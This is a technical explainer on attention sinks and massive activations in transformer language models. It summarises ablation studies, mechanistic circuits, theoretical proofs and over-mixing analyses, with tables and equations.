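If massive activations serve only to produce a constant vector, their exact values in a given prompt shouldn't matter, but removing them should greatly reduce the model's accuracy. Mingjie Sun and colleagues tested both predictions by setting the activations either to zero or to their average over 100 sequences at the layer where they first appear, then running the rest of the model as normal. The table shows mean accuracy over five multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests.

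| Model and change | Perplexity on WikiText | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama 2 7B, set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Llama 2 13B, set to the mean | 4.88 | 71.92% |

When the massive activations are set to zero, both models score slightly below the 40% that random guessing would give on these tests. Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero does no harm. When the massive activations are fixed at their mean, both models work as well as before, so the models don't need them for information about the text. They function as constants, although they are stored in a token's vector and not among the model's parameters.

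The collapse shows that these trained models depend on massive activations. A model that never learned to rely on them might perform just as well, but only training experiments can test that.

### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 produces a similar result through different components. It uses learned position vectors, and each attention head adds a learned constant, or bias, to every query. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in the 124-million-parameter version to an interaction between these two features and the first feed-forward block in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*.

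Writing the query as W_q xᵢ + b_q and the key as W_k xⱼ + b_k, where xᵢ and xⱼ are the inputs for the two tokens, splits their dot product into four terms. Two are the same for every key and cancel in softmax. The remaining two are

(W_q xᵢ) · (W_k xⱼ) + b_q · (W_k xⱼ)

The first term compares the two tokens. The second depends only on the token receiving attention, so it raises or lowers that token's logit by the same amount for every query. The bias b_q corresponds to the shared numbers 4 and 2 in the example above. In most of the deeper layers, the second term is much larger for the first token than for any other.

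It is so large because the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position one into a signal with extreme values in channels 138, 378 and 447. These are the channels where the query bias, passed back through the key matrix, has the most effect in nearly all layers. Ran-Milo and colleagues confirmed the circuit with interventions on 300 inputs of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of the input to the first token, over layers 4 to 11 of 12.

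| Intervention | Weight on the first token | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100.0% |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 | 44.7% |
| Give the first token the vector for position two | 0.017 | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 | 17.5% |
| Erase the first token's word embedding | 0.561 | 99.7% |
| Skip all feed-forward blocks | 0.283 | 50.3% |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens one and two | 0.035 | 6.2% |
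| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 0.557 | 99.0% |
| Zero the key weights for the three extreme channels | 0.367 | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random channels | 0.563 | 100.0% |

If attention were spread evenly, the first token would get a weight of about 0.034. Giving it the second token's position vector lowers its weight below that, while erasing the word itself changes almost nothing. The two swaps show that later layers respond to the position signal after the feed-forward block has processed it, rather than to the raw vector. However, the first token still receives about seven times an even share when the query biases are set to zero, so the circuit explains much but not all of the sink in GPT-2.

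None of the mechanism's three parts is essential in other models. Llama has sinks but no query biases, and Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a constant feature in the input could serve the same purpose in such models. Gu and colleagues found sinks in a model without position encodings, and other researchers have found them in transformers without feed-forward blocks. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training can build a sink from whatever components are available, and that a fix aimed at one component may fail in a model that uses another.

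### The single-layer account

Massive activations also appear abruptly in Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces them to layer 7. Up to layer 6, RMSNorm gives all tokens outputs of similar size. In layer 7, the normalisation before the feed-forward block gives the first token a much larger output, because the token's largest values lie in channels with large learned gains. The feed-forward block then makes the token's vector hundreds of times larger. After that, the first token's vector points in nearly the same direction for every input. This constant direction cannot come from a fixed embedding, because the model has no dedicated BOS token and the first token is an ordinary word.

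This largely agrees with Shangwen Sun and colleagues, who also trace massive activations to a sudden jump in one or two early feed-forward blocks. The two accounts appear to disagree about RMSNorm mainly because they write the equations differently. Shangwen Sun and colleagues absorb the learned gains into the weight matrices that follow, so their formula counts any amplification by the gains as part of the feed-forward block, while Shi and colleagues keep the gains separate and can measure their contribution.

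Researchers disagree about what causes sinks. Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from massive activations, not from softmax. In their account, these activations collapse the first token's representation before it enters attention. However, they also observe a sink in the attention block of layer 7, which runs before the feed-forward block that creates the massive activations. Their explanation is that the first token's vector already has a rigid direction by then. If so, a rigid direction can be enough to cause a sink without massive activations.

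### Why repeated tokens break the mechanism

The mechanism depends on the first token being different from the rest. A sequence that repeats a single token removes that difference, and Gu and colleagues proved why the sink rate in Llama and Mistral then falls to zero.

Suppose that every token is the same word and that the model adds no position vectors to the embeddings. All tokens then enter the first layer with the same vector, so in each head they have the same value vector v. The head's output at position i is

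aᵢ₁v + aᵢ₂v + … + aᵢᵢv = v

because the weights sum to one. Every token gets exactly the output it would get if it attended only to itself, however the head divides its attention. The feed-forward block then turns equal inputs into equal outputs, and the same argument applies at every later layer. All the tokens follow the path of the first token and acquire the same massive activations.

With every token a potential sink, none stands out. In a model without position encodings, all the logits are equal, so each of t tokens receives a weight of 1/t. Rotary encodings make the logits differ with distance, but only within limits. If no logit has a magnitude above ξ, no token can receive more than

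exp(2ξ) / (exp(2ξ) + t − 1)

which falls towards zero as the sequence grows. GPT-2 XL escapes the problem because its position vectors keep the repeated tokens distinct.

The effect also appears when the text starts with a BOS token, although the repeated words then differ from the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the residual vector in an early layer of Llama 2 grew longer with each repetition of a word, until it was about as long as the vector for BOS. This fits the proof above, because with each repetition a larger share of the tokens the word attends to are identical to it. The paper found similar patterns in the first Llama, Llama 3 and Mistral. It links them to a known failure in which a model asked to repeat a word many times drifts into unrelated text, because the mechanism that marks the first token also marks the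 repeated ones by mistake.

### Whether a sink needs massive activations

Massive activations harm low-precision arithmetic, so engineers would like to train models without them. If sinks depended on massive activations, removing the activations would also remove the sinks. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained versions of their seven-billion-parameter model in which such large values are difficult to produce or useless. The peak in the table is the largest activation in the residual stream.

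| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation for queries and keys only | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of each block, which stops any single block from writing a value in the thousands. In the version that normalises the input only for queries and keys, the peak activation is 92, too low to count as massive under the definition above, but the sink rate falls by only four points. DynamicTanh replaces RMSNorm with a function that squashes each entry separately, so a huge value in one channel no longer shrinks the others and cannot produce the sparse vector that the usual mechanism relies on. Even so, the sink rate rises, and the first token is still the sink.

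These results show that a model can learn sinks without massive activations and predict text just as well. Massive activations are the usual way for a pre-norm model to give its first token a constant key, but not the only way. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report only that the DynamicTanh model uses other strategies, so it is unclear how that model does it.

Gu and colleagues obtained a compatible result by moving normalisation to after each addition in their 60-million-parameter model. The sink rate fell from 18.18% to 13.54%. The residual stream no longer contained massive activations, but they still appeared just before each normalisation. This shows that massive activations need not persist from layer to layer, but it is weaker evidence that sinks can exist without them.

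The quadratic amplifier is not essential either. Shangwen Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with a single linear layer in one run and with more attention layers in another. The peaks fell to 688 and 637, respectively, and built up over many layers instead of appearing in one. The sink rates were 58.9% and 73.9%, both above the baseline, although perplexity worsened to 12.5 and 10.8.

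Larger massive activations do not produce more sinks. Training without weight decay raised the peak activation to 12,275 but lowered the sink rate. In another run, the training loss counted only predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, and the peak reached 38,470 with a sink rate of just 13.0%. Once the massive activations are large enough to dominate the normalised vector, making them larger hardly changes that vector.

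Fine-tuning experiments by Shi and colleagues also suggest that models can adapt to losing the first token's usual role. In Qwen3-4B, they erased some or all of the first token's input to attention in the layers after layer 7. Erasing the 10% of channels with the largest gains slightly raised the average score on five benchmarks, from 64.43% to 64.91%. Erasing all the channels in a finished model cut the score to 37.89%, but the model scored 62.24% when they fine-tuned it with the channels already erased. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the sudden change.

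### How much room a head needs

A default key has to lie close to most queries while ordinary keys lie further away, which is harder in a head with few dimensions. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.35 in magnitude in 8 dimensions, compared with 0.09 in 128, so ordinary keys in a narrow head will often point towards the queries by chance.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the size of the heads in two ways. They first kept 32 heads per layer and changed the number of dimensions in each. They then kept the total number of dimensions at 4,096, so reducing the size of each head increased the number of heads.

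| Dimensions per head | Sink rate with 32 heads | Perplexity | Sink rate with 4,096 dimensions in total | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.1% | 11.3 | 11.0% | 10.7 |
| 16 | 9.8% | 10.8 | 30.8% | 10.4 |
| 32 | 27.9% | 10.5 | 41.1% | 10.3 |
| 64 | 37.7% | 10.3 | 44.1% | 10.2 |
| 128 | 46.0% | 10.1 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 256 | – | – | 52.1% | 10.1 |

With 32 heads, shrinking each head also shrinks the attention block and makes the model worse, which could lower the sink rate. The runs with a fixed total dimension reduce this problem, and the sink rate still falls from 46.0% to 11.0% as the dimension per head drops from 128 to 8. The number of heads matters less. With 128 dimensions per head, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the rate only from 37.1% to 46.0%.

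Gu and colleagues had concluded that multi-head design does not affect whether sinks emerge. They trained their small model with 8, 4, 2 and 1 heads per layer and found sink rates of 18.18%, 10.68%, 12.95% and 19.50%, with no clear trend. But the model's vectors have 768 entries, so these heads had 96, 192, 384 and 768 dimensions, all more than the sizes at which the rate drops sharply in the seven-billion-parameter model. The measurements are also coarse, because a ten-layer model with one head per layer has only ten heads, each accounting for ten percentage points of the sink rate. The two sets of results are compatible if a head needs a few dozen dimensions to keep a default key apart from ordinary ones and gains much less from more.

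## Why weights that must sum to one make a default key useful

Training produces default keys in many models, using different components each time, so they probably lower the loss. The usual explanation, called the no-op argument, is that a head often has nothing useful to add and softmax gives it no direct way to add nothing. A rival explanation is that gradient descent on softmax concentrates attention on one token whether or not the model needs it.

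### The no-op argument

A head that responds to apostrophes or closing brackets is useful at only a few positions. Anything it adds to the residual stream elsewhere is noise for later layers and may also blend tokens too much, which the next section covers.

The weights still sum to one at those positions, so the head's output there can be near zero only if the value vectors it averages are short or cancel out. Shortening every value vector would also shrink the output at the apostrophes, because the head uses the same value matrix at all positions.

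The value vectors could also cancel each other out. If a head spread its weight evenly over 1,000 value vectors of length 1 that pointed in independent random directions, their average would have a length of about 0.03. But this fails near the start of a text, where there are few vectors to average. The second token can attend to only two, and their average would have a length of about 0.71. Averaging also preserves any component that the vectors share.

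The head's remaining option is to put nearly all the weight on a single token with a very short value vector. A default key lets the head do this at most positions and still become active when another token's logit rises above the sink's.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, put a number on how short the sink's value must be. Suppose the sink receives at least 1 − ε of the weight, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. The other tokens can then cancel at most εV of what the sink contributes, so

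length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

With V = 1 and both ε and δ at 0.01, the limit is 0.02. Raising ε to 0.5 raises the limit to 1.02, which is no restriction. A head that sends half its weight to the first token could therefore be idle because the values cancel, but one that sends 99% there can be idle only if that token's value is close to zero.

### How the required logit grows with context

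For a sink to take a share w of the weight against n other keys that all have logit 0, its logit must be

z = ln(w / (1 − w)) + ln n

For 99% of the weight against 999 other keys, this gives a logit of 4.6 + 6.9 = 11.5. The table shows what happens to a sink with that logit as the text gets longer.

| Other keys | Weight on a sink with logit 11.5 | Logit needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.999 | 9.2 |
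| 999 | 0.990 | 11.5 |
| 9,999 | 0.908 | 13.8 |
| 99,999 | 0.497 | 16.1 |
| 999,999 | 0.090 | 18.4 |

With 99,999 other keys, the sink gets only about half the weight. The required logit rises with the logarithm of the context length, by 2.3 for every tenfold increase. Real logits also vary, which raises the required logit further because the exponential gives disproportionate weight to the high ones. If the other logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, every entry in the last column rises by about 2.

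A strong sink also makes it harder for the head to become active. If one of 1,000 tokens is a sink with a logit of 11.5, a relevant token needs a logit of about 16.1 to take 99% of the weight.

Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues that a model with a fixed vocabulary has a limited range of logits, so attention that is sharp at ordinary lengths must eventually spread out as the text grows. Barbero and colleagues expect the same to happen in heads that switch between a sink and a relevant token. A head that uses the sink as a no-op at training lengths may therefore let other tokens affect its output at much greater lengths.

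### Heads that are idle on some inputs

The Gemma 7B head in which BOS had the shortest value is one of these switching heads, and it is in the first layer. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to BOS. The apostrophe has the longest value in the prompt, so the head writes a large update when it attends to the apostrophe and a small one when it attends to BOS. Barbero and colleagues compare this behavior to an if-else statement. A first-layer head can do this without massive activations because BOS enters the network with the same embedding every time.

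Other heads respond to the type of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) describes head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, which attends to varied tokens in computer code from GitHub but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, the model's loss rose markedly on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia. This shows that the model can do without the head's output on Wikipedia text, which an attention map alone could not show. They report that many heads depend on context in a similar way, and they chose this one because its condition is easy to interpret.

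Fesser and colleagues directly tested the value vector's role in image models. Some sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting these vectors to zero barely affected the final representations, but replacing them with ordinary ones, or blocking attention to the sink, was disruptive. They also found sinks with value vectors of normal length, which a later section covers.

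Gu and colleagues ran a similar test during training. They gave every head in their 60-million-parameter model an extra slot with a learned key and a fixed value vector, and varied the length of that vector across training runs.

| Length of the slot's value | Sink rate at the slot | Sink rate at token 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.34% | 0.00% | 3.72 |
| 1 | 70.03% | 0.06% | 3.72 |
| 5 | 44.43% | 3.71% | 3.72 |
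| 20 | 1.51% | 25.88% | 3.71 |

Heads use the slot as a sink when it adds little to the output. When its value vector is long, the sink returns to the first token, whose value vector the model can learn to keep short. The no-op argument predicts this result. If heads needed only a constant key to collect spare attention weight, the length of the value vector wouldn't matter.

### How the sink grows in a small model

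Guo and colleagues designed the Bigram-Backcopy task to track how a head learns to be idle. Its sequences start with BOS and continue with characters from a vocabulary of 64. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character and come from a sample of Shakespeare. After three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, the next character is instead a copy of the one before the trigger, so "a" followed by "t" leads to another "a".

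In a transformer with one layer and one head, the feed-forward block learned to predict the random characters from the current character alone, while the attention head learned to do the copying. The head attends to the previous character at a trigger and to BOS, which has the shortest value vector, everywhere else. Removing the head ruined the copying but did not affect the other predictions.

Both kinds of prediction were nearly perfect after about 1,000 training steps, but the sink kept getting stronger. Its logit levelled off only after about 100,000 steps, while its value kept shrinking.

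A simplified model explains the slow growth. Guo and colleagues assumed that the feed-forward block already predicts the correct probabilities p, so at an ordinary character the model's output before the final softmax is

log p + wβ + (1 − w)c

where w is the weight on BOS, β is the value of BOS, and c is the average contribution of the other tokens. The last two terms do no harm if they add the same number to every entry, because softmax ignores it. If β is such a constant vector, the only error comes from the leak (1 − w)c. For a large sink logit α, the leak is roughly proportional to exp(−α), and the loss it causes is roughly proportional to its square. The gradient on α therefore shrinks like exp(−2α), and the logit grows as

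α ≈ ½ ln t

where t is training time. Training ten times as long adds only 1.15 to the logit. The value changes too. With α held fixed and large, training removes almost everything from β except its average entry. For a random starting vector with 64 entries, that makes it about eight times shorter.

The two changes strengthen each other, which Guo and colleagues call mutual reinforcement. A shorter value vector makes it safer to put weight on BOS because the vector adds less to the output, and more weight on BOS makes any content left in that vector more harmful.

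Under the theorem, the loss is also at its minimum for any α, even a small one, if β exactly cancels the other tokens' contribution. The simplified model therefore doesn't need a sink, but this depends on the assumption that every sequence contains the same number of each character, which makes c constant. In real text, c changes from one sequence to the next, so a fixed β cannot cancel the other tokens' contribution in every sequence.

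Guo and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a full-sized model, using checkpoints saved during the training of OLMo-7B. In layer 24, the share of attention on the first token and on full stops rose quickly to between 90% and 100%. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, the values of these tokens shrank while the gap between their logits and those of other tokens grew. The finished model gave nearly the same sink logit for 128 different query tokens, as expected of a default key. The timing fits mutual reinforcement, but the evidence comes from one layer and variations on one short prompt about summer and winter, and Guo and colleagues consider the evidence for logarithmic growth in OLMo inconclusive.

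### A proof that some tasks require a sink

These experiments show that trained heads use sinks to stay idle, but not that they need sinks to do so. Yuval Ran-Milo proves in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* that softmax attention cannot solve one simple task without a sink, however it is trained.

The task is trigger-conditional: the model must respond at one marked token and output zero everywhere else. Each token is a vector with at least five entries. The first three entries show whether the token is BOS, the trigger or an ordinary token, and the rest hold random content from a continuous distribution with bounded density. BOS is always first and has no content. The trigger is equally likely to be at any later position j, where the correct output is the average of all tokens so far except BOS:

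(x₂ + x₃ + … + xⱼ) / (j − 1)

At every other position, the correct output is the zero vector. The model's error is the largest distance between its output and the correct one, over all possible inputs and positions.

For a single layer, the theorem applies to any sequence length of at least four. A softmax model with low enough error must put nearly all its attention on BOS at every non-trigger position, for nearly all inputs. Precisely, for every ε > 0 and δ > 0, there is an η > 0 such that any softmax model with error at most η gives BOS a weight of at least 1 − ε at every non-trigger position, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs.

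The proof assumes that a model has a tiny error η but no strong sink, and derives a contradiction.

1. BOS can attend only to itself, and the correct output there is zero. Its value can therefore have a length of at most η.

2. An ordinary token x in position 2 can attend only to BOS and itself, and the correct output is again zero. BOS contributes at most η, so x's own contribution can have a length of at most 2η. If x gives itself a weight of 0.1 and η is 0.001, its value can be no longer than 0.02. Similar limits hold further along the sequence, because adding keys can only lower the weights of the existing ones. Without a strong sink, the model must give very short values to a whole range of ordinary tokens.

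3. Now let one of those tokens, z, come just before a trigger t. The correct output is (z + t)/2. But the values of BOS and z are both close to zero, so the actual output is almost exactly a multiple of the trigger's value, whatever z contains. Two versions of z that differ by 1 in a single content entry should produce outputs that are 0.5 apart. The model can move its output only along one line, the direction of the trigger's value. With at least two content entries, the proof can always choose one in which the required difference doesn't lie along that line. The error therefore cannot be as small as assumed.

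The argument needs one more step for positions after the trigger. The trigger's value vector must be long, because a trigger in position 2 has to reproduce itself. Later tokens must therefore give the trigger almost no weight. The rest of the argument is the same as before.

The proof formalizes the conflict over the value matrix. The head needs informative values at the trigger, so it cannot shorten them to keep its output small elsewhere. It also cannot rely on values cancelling each other out, as they could in Guo and colleagues' simplified model, because the proof uses random content and very short sequences.

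Attention without normalisation avoids the problem. In ReLU attention, a weight equals the logit if the logit is positive and zero otherwise. Here, each weight is also divided by the number of tokens so far, excluding BOS. In Ran-Milo's explicit solution, the logit is 1 when the querying token is the trigger and the other token is not BOS, and 0 otherwise. This produces the exact average at the trigger. At every other token, all the weights are zero, so the output is zero too. BOS never receives any weight.

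Small trained models behaved as predicted. Across 1,000 test sequences of 16 tokens, a single softmax head gave BOS nearly all its weight at non-trigger positions, while a ReLU head gave it almost none. In a softmax model with four layers of four heads, every layer had at least one sink head, but one head in the last layer had no sink.

### What the theorems leave open

The task is synthetic and much stricter than modeling real text, because the model must output almost exactly zero at every idle position on every possible input. A language model can still work well with small unwanted updates if they rarely change its predictions, so the theorem doesn't show how strong a sink in a real model has to be.

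The result for several layers is much weaker. For inputs whose trigger is in position 3 or later, it guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BOS receives at least 1 − ε of the weight in at least one layer and at one position that is neither BOS nor the trigger. The other layers and positions could have no sinks, so the theorem cannot explain why 78% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B have strong ones.

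The models in the theorems also have only one head per layer and no residual connections or feed-forward blocks. In a full transformer, a second head could in principle cancel the first one's unwanted output, or a later block could remove it. Ran-Milo's multi-layer experiments included several heads and residual connections, and sinks still formed, but an experiment cannot prove that the sinks were necessary.

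The proof requires that the sum of the weights never falls below some fixed positive number, and that each existing weight stays the same or falls when a new key appears. Softmax meets both conditions, and so does any rule that divides positive scores by their sum. Softmax-off-by-one fails the first condition because its weights can add up to nearly zero.

### Training without the sum constraint

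If requiring the weights to sum to one causes sinks in language models too, models without that constraint should not have them. Gu and colleagues tested this in their 60-million-parameter model by replacing the exponential in softmax with other functions, with and without dividing by the total.

| Score for each token | Divided by the total | Sink rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | yes | 18.18% | 3.73 |
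| Sigmoid | no | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | yes | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| ELU + 1 | no | 0.80% | 3.69 |
| Plain dot product | no | 0.00% | 3.99 |

The sigmoid function maps each logit independently to a number between 0 and 1. ELU + 1 also has only positive outputs, but it has no upper limit. When the scores aren't divided by their sum, a sigmoid head can be idle by giving every token a score near zero, and sinks almost disappear. With division, sinks return at a higher rate than under softmax. This is the cleanest comparison in the set because division is the only difference between the two sigmoid models. It also shows that the exponential in softmax doesn't cause the sink.

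When a model doesn't divide its attention scores by their sum, the scores aren't shares of a total, so Gu and colleagues did that division afterwards, only to measure the sink rate. The low rates therefore mean that the first token's score didn't dominate even relative to the other tokens' scores.

A model that uses the plain dot product can give tokens negative weights, which let a head subtract one token's value from another's. This model has no sinks either, but its loss is clearly worse. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks arise at least partly because normalisation makes each token's weight depend on the others.

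The result also holds in models with one billion parameters, where switching from softmax to sigmoid without division cut the sink rate from 45.11% to 2.46%. The loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10, making perplexity about 3% higher. The sigmoid model had no massive activations and remained stable during later fine-tuning. In the small models, the sigmoid version had the lower loss, so neither version was consistently better in these runs. A language model can therefore work about as well without sinks if its heads have another way to be idle.

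### The gradient-flow account

Normalisation could also produce sinks by changing how a model learns, even without idle heads. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) argue in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* that training favours concentrated attention even when evenly spread attention would work equally well.

The analysis covers a single output, a₁v₁ + … + aₚvₚ, in which both the logits behind the weights a and the value vectors v can change. Many combinations of weights and values give the same output. For example, the weights could be equal and the values average to that output, or one token could have all the weight and that output as its value. Training uses a logistic loss, which favors outputs that point in a fixed target direction.

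Let uⱼ measure how far token j's value points in the target direction, and let ū be the average of these numbers weighted by attention. If the target direction has length 1, gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, changes the logits and values at the rates

change in zⱼ = γ aⱼ (uⱼ − ū)

change in uⱼ = γ aⱼ

where γ is a positive number that shrinks as the loss falls. A token with a better value than average gains weight, and a token with more weight improves its value faster. With two tokens, equal weights and u = (1, 0), the logits change at rates of 0.25γ and −0.25γ, while both values improve at 0.5γ. Once the weights have moved to 0.6 and 0.4, the first token's value is improving one and a half times as fast as the second's.

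Varre and colleagues prove that this continues until the token with the best initial value has all the weight, assuming that all logits start equal and no two tokens start with the same u. The process is slow, because the guaranteed concentration grows only with the logarithm of training time. With a squared-error loss, it stops partway. The average ū appears in the equations only because softmax weights must sum to one. In the paper's simulations, sigmoid and ReLU attention did not show the same effect.

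If every position in a text has the same target and the same token starts with the best value, all positions end up attending to that token, which makes it a sink. Varre and colleagues therefore argue that a head needing to add a constant vector could get it from many tokens together, and that training makes it use just one.

The theory shows how attention can become concentrated, but it fits poorly with the sinks in language models. In the theory's model, the value vector of the token that attention concentrates on keeps growing in the target direction, whereas the sinks in Gemma, Llama and OLMo have unusually short value vectors. The theory also doesn't explain why attention concentrates on the first token, because it assumes which value is best at the start. Concentrated attention also isn't always a sink, since a head can attend entirely to one relevant word.

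### Separating need from training bias

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Under either one, sinks should disappear with unnormalised sigmoid attention, so Gu and colleagues' results do not distinguish between them. Varre and colleagues compared two seven-billion-parameter models with matched training and found that softmax heads put far more weight on their top token than sigmoid heads did, which also fits both accounts. They also trained small transformers to repeat a pair of tokens after a stretch of random ones. Normalised positive attention produced more sink heads, but the random stretch also favoured idle heads.

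Ran-Milo's theorems show that the need for a sink can be enough on its own to produce one, because they hold for every accurate solution, regardless of the training procedure. They don't establish whether training would also produce sinks where they aren't needed.

Varre and colleagues tested whether training biases models toward concentrated attention by using a task that doesn't require it. Every token in a sequence reveals the correct label, so any distribution of attention works. A softmax model with one layer and one head still relied on so few tokens that changing one could often reverse its answer. The effect faded as they added heads and layers. This is good evidence that the bias exists, but the model concentrated on informative tokens rather than an empty one.

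In the Bigram-Backcopy task, the sink keeps growing after the predictions are nearly perfect. In Guo and colleagues' simplified model, a stronger sink still reduces a small remaining error, so this late growth still seems slightly useful, even though it also looks like a bias.

The most useful test keeps softmax and gives heads another way to be idle. Sinks should then fade if they come from a need for no-ops, but remain if softmax training produces them regardless. Gated attention comes close to this test because its weights still sum to one, but a head can shrink its output afterwards. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, counts the success of gates as strong causal support for the no-op argument, and the near-zero sink rate of Qwen3.5 also supports it. Neither account has explained why gates failed to reduce the sink in the one-million-parameter models. A gate also changes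 the gradients that reach the logits and values, so a stricter experiment would vary how often a task requires a head to be idle without changing the architecture. If the no-op argument is right, the sink should weaken as idle positions become rarer and vanish when there are none.

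## How a sink limits the mixing of information between tokens

When a head puts nearly all its weight on the sink, it adds almost no information from other tokens to the token it is updating. Barbero and colleagues argue that this is useful because a deep model that reads a long text risks over-mixing, where attention averages the tokens together so often that the model loses the distinctions between them. In their view, sinks slow this down by keeping many heads from mixing tokens.

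### Rank collapse

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so attention computes averages. In the example below, each of three tokens holds a single number, and every layer replaces that number with the plain average of all the numbers the token can attend to.

| Layers applied | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 18 | 26 |
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 18 |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

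The differences halve with every layer, and every token's number approaches that of the first token, which attends only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (Lee, 2025) compares this process to mixing paints, which swirl at first and end up as one colour.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved a similar result for learned attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward blocks. Let V be a matrix whose rows are the tokens' vectors, and let V̄ be the matrix in which every row is the average of those rows. Rank collapse means that

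‖V − V̄‖ < Δ

for a small threshold Δ, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The name comes from the fact that a matrix with identical rows has rank 1, although V can keep its full rank however small Δ is.

The distance shrinks much faster in Dong and colleagues' result than in the example. As tokens become more alike, so do their queries, so the head gives them more similar weights and their next averages are even more alike. With the constants in their bound set to 1, each layer cubes the distance, taking it from 0.1 to 0.001 and then to 0.000000001.

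A causal mask does not prevent the collapse. Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* that it happens at an exponential rate whenever all tokens can attend, directly or through other tokens, to one common token. Under a causal mask, every token can attend to the first token.

Complete transformers avoid rank collapse mainly because their residual connections provide a path that skips every attention block and preserves the tokens' original differences. Feed-forward blocks also slow the collapse. Dong and colleagues concluded that layer normalisation makes no difference, but Wu and colleagues constructed value matrices for which it prevents complete collapse. Over-mixing in a working language model therefore removes some of the differences between tokens but does not reduce them all to a single vector.

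### Why the sink depends on the residual stream

Without residual connections, a sink would speed up the collapse. If tokens 2 and 3 in the example gave 80% of their weight to token 1 and split the rest evenly, one layer would change their values to 11.6 and 12.4, instead of 14 and 18. Wu and colleagues infer from their bound that more focused attention slows the collapse, but this cannot be true when all tokens focus on the same one.

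With a residual connection, the layer adds its output to the token's number instead of replacing it. If the sink gets all the attention weight and has a value of zero, the numbers stay at 10, 18 and 26. Fesser and colleagues point out that the value doesn't have to be zero. A sink that adds the same vector to every token leaves the differences between tokens unchanged, though a long shared vector would make the tokens' vectors point in more similar directions.

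### Representational collapse

Representational collapse is a related problem that arises as the text gets longer, whereas rank collapse arises with depth. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino et al., 2024) compares a text with a copy in which the last token is repeated. It proves that the final vectors of the last token in each text become arbitrarily close as the text grows, if the effect of position fades with distance. The model predicts the next token from that vector, so at some length it can no longer respond differently to the two texts.

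The 2025 paper on sinks restates the condition for a single text whose last two tokens, n − 1 and n, are the same:

‖vₙ − vₙ₋₁‖ < Δ

The last two tokens average over almost the same set of vectors, and one extra vector among thousands barely changes the average. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, because two vectors that each lie within Δ/2 of the average lie within Δ of each other. The reverse doesn't hold, because the last two tokens can be alike while the others remain distinct.

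Limited numerical precision makes the problem worse. The unweighted average of n numbers, one of them zero and the rest ones, is 1 − 1/n. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, this rounds to 1 once n exceeds 512, the same result as if every number were one.

Gemma 7B showed the effect much earlier. Once a row of ones in the prompt reached about 50 digits, adding another 1 changed the final vector by little more than the rounding error. Random digits delayed the collapse, and a comma after every third digit kept the vectors distinct. In a related test, Google's Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones ending in zero, and it began to answer incorrectly at about 300 digits.

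### The sensitivity bound

To connect over-mixing with sinks, Barbero and colleagues asked how strongly a small change in one token can affect another. They derived the bound

‖∂vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ × the sum, over all paths from i to j, of ā₁ × ā₂ × … × ā_L

The left side measures how sensitive token j's vector after L layers is to token i's initial vector. On the right, C is the largest factor by which any layer's weights can stretch a change. A path goes from token i to token j in one step per layer, and each step either stays at the same token or moves to a later one.

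Each ā is the strength of one step. For a step from token s to token t, it is the total weight that t gives to s, added up over all heads in that layer. If s and t are the same token, the residual connection adds 1. (The theorem as printed adds 1/H, where H is the number of heads, but the proof adds 1/H once per head, which comes to 1.)

Sinks reduce the sum because the attention weight a head gives to BOS cannot carry the effect of a changed word. BOS comes before the changed word and attends only to itself, so the change cannot reach it.

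### An example with one head and three layers

With one head, a token's attention weights sum to 1 and its residual connection adds another 1. Each layer therefore doubles the total strength of the paths that reach a token from all starting tokens. After three layers, the total is 2³ = 8.

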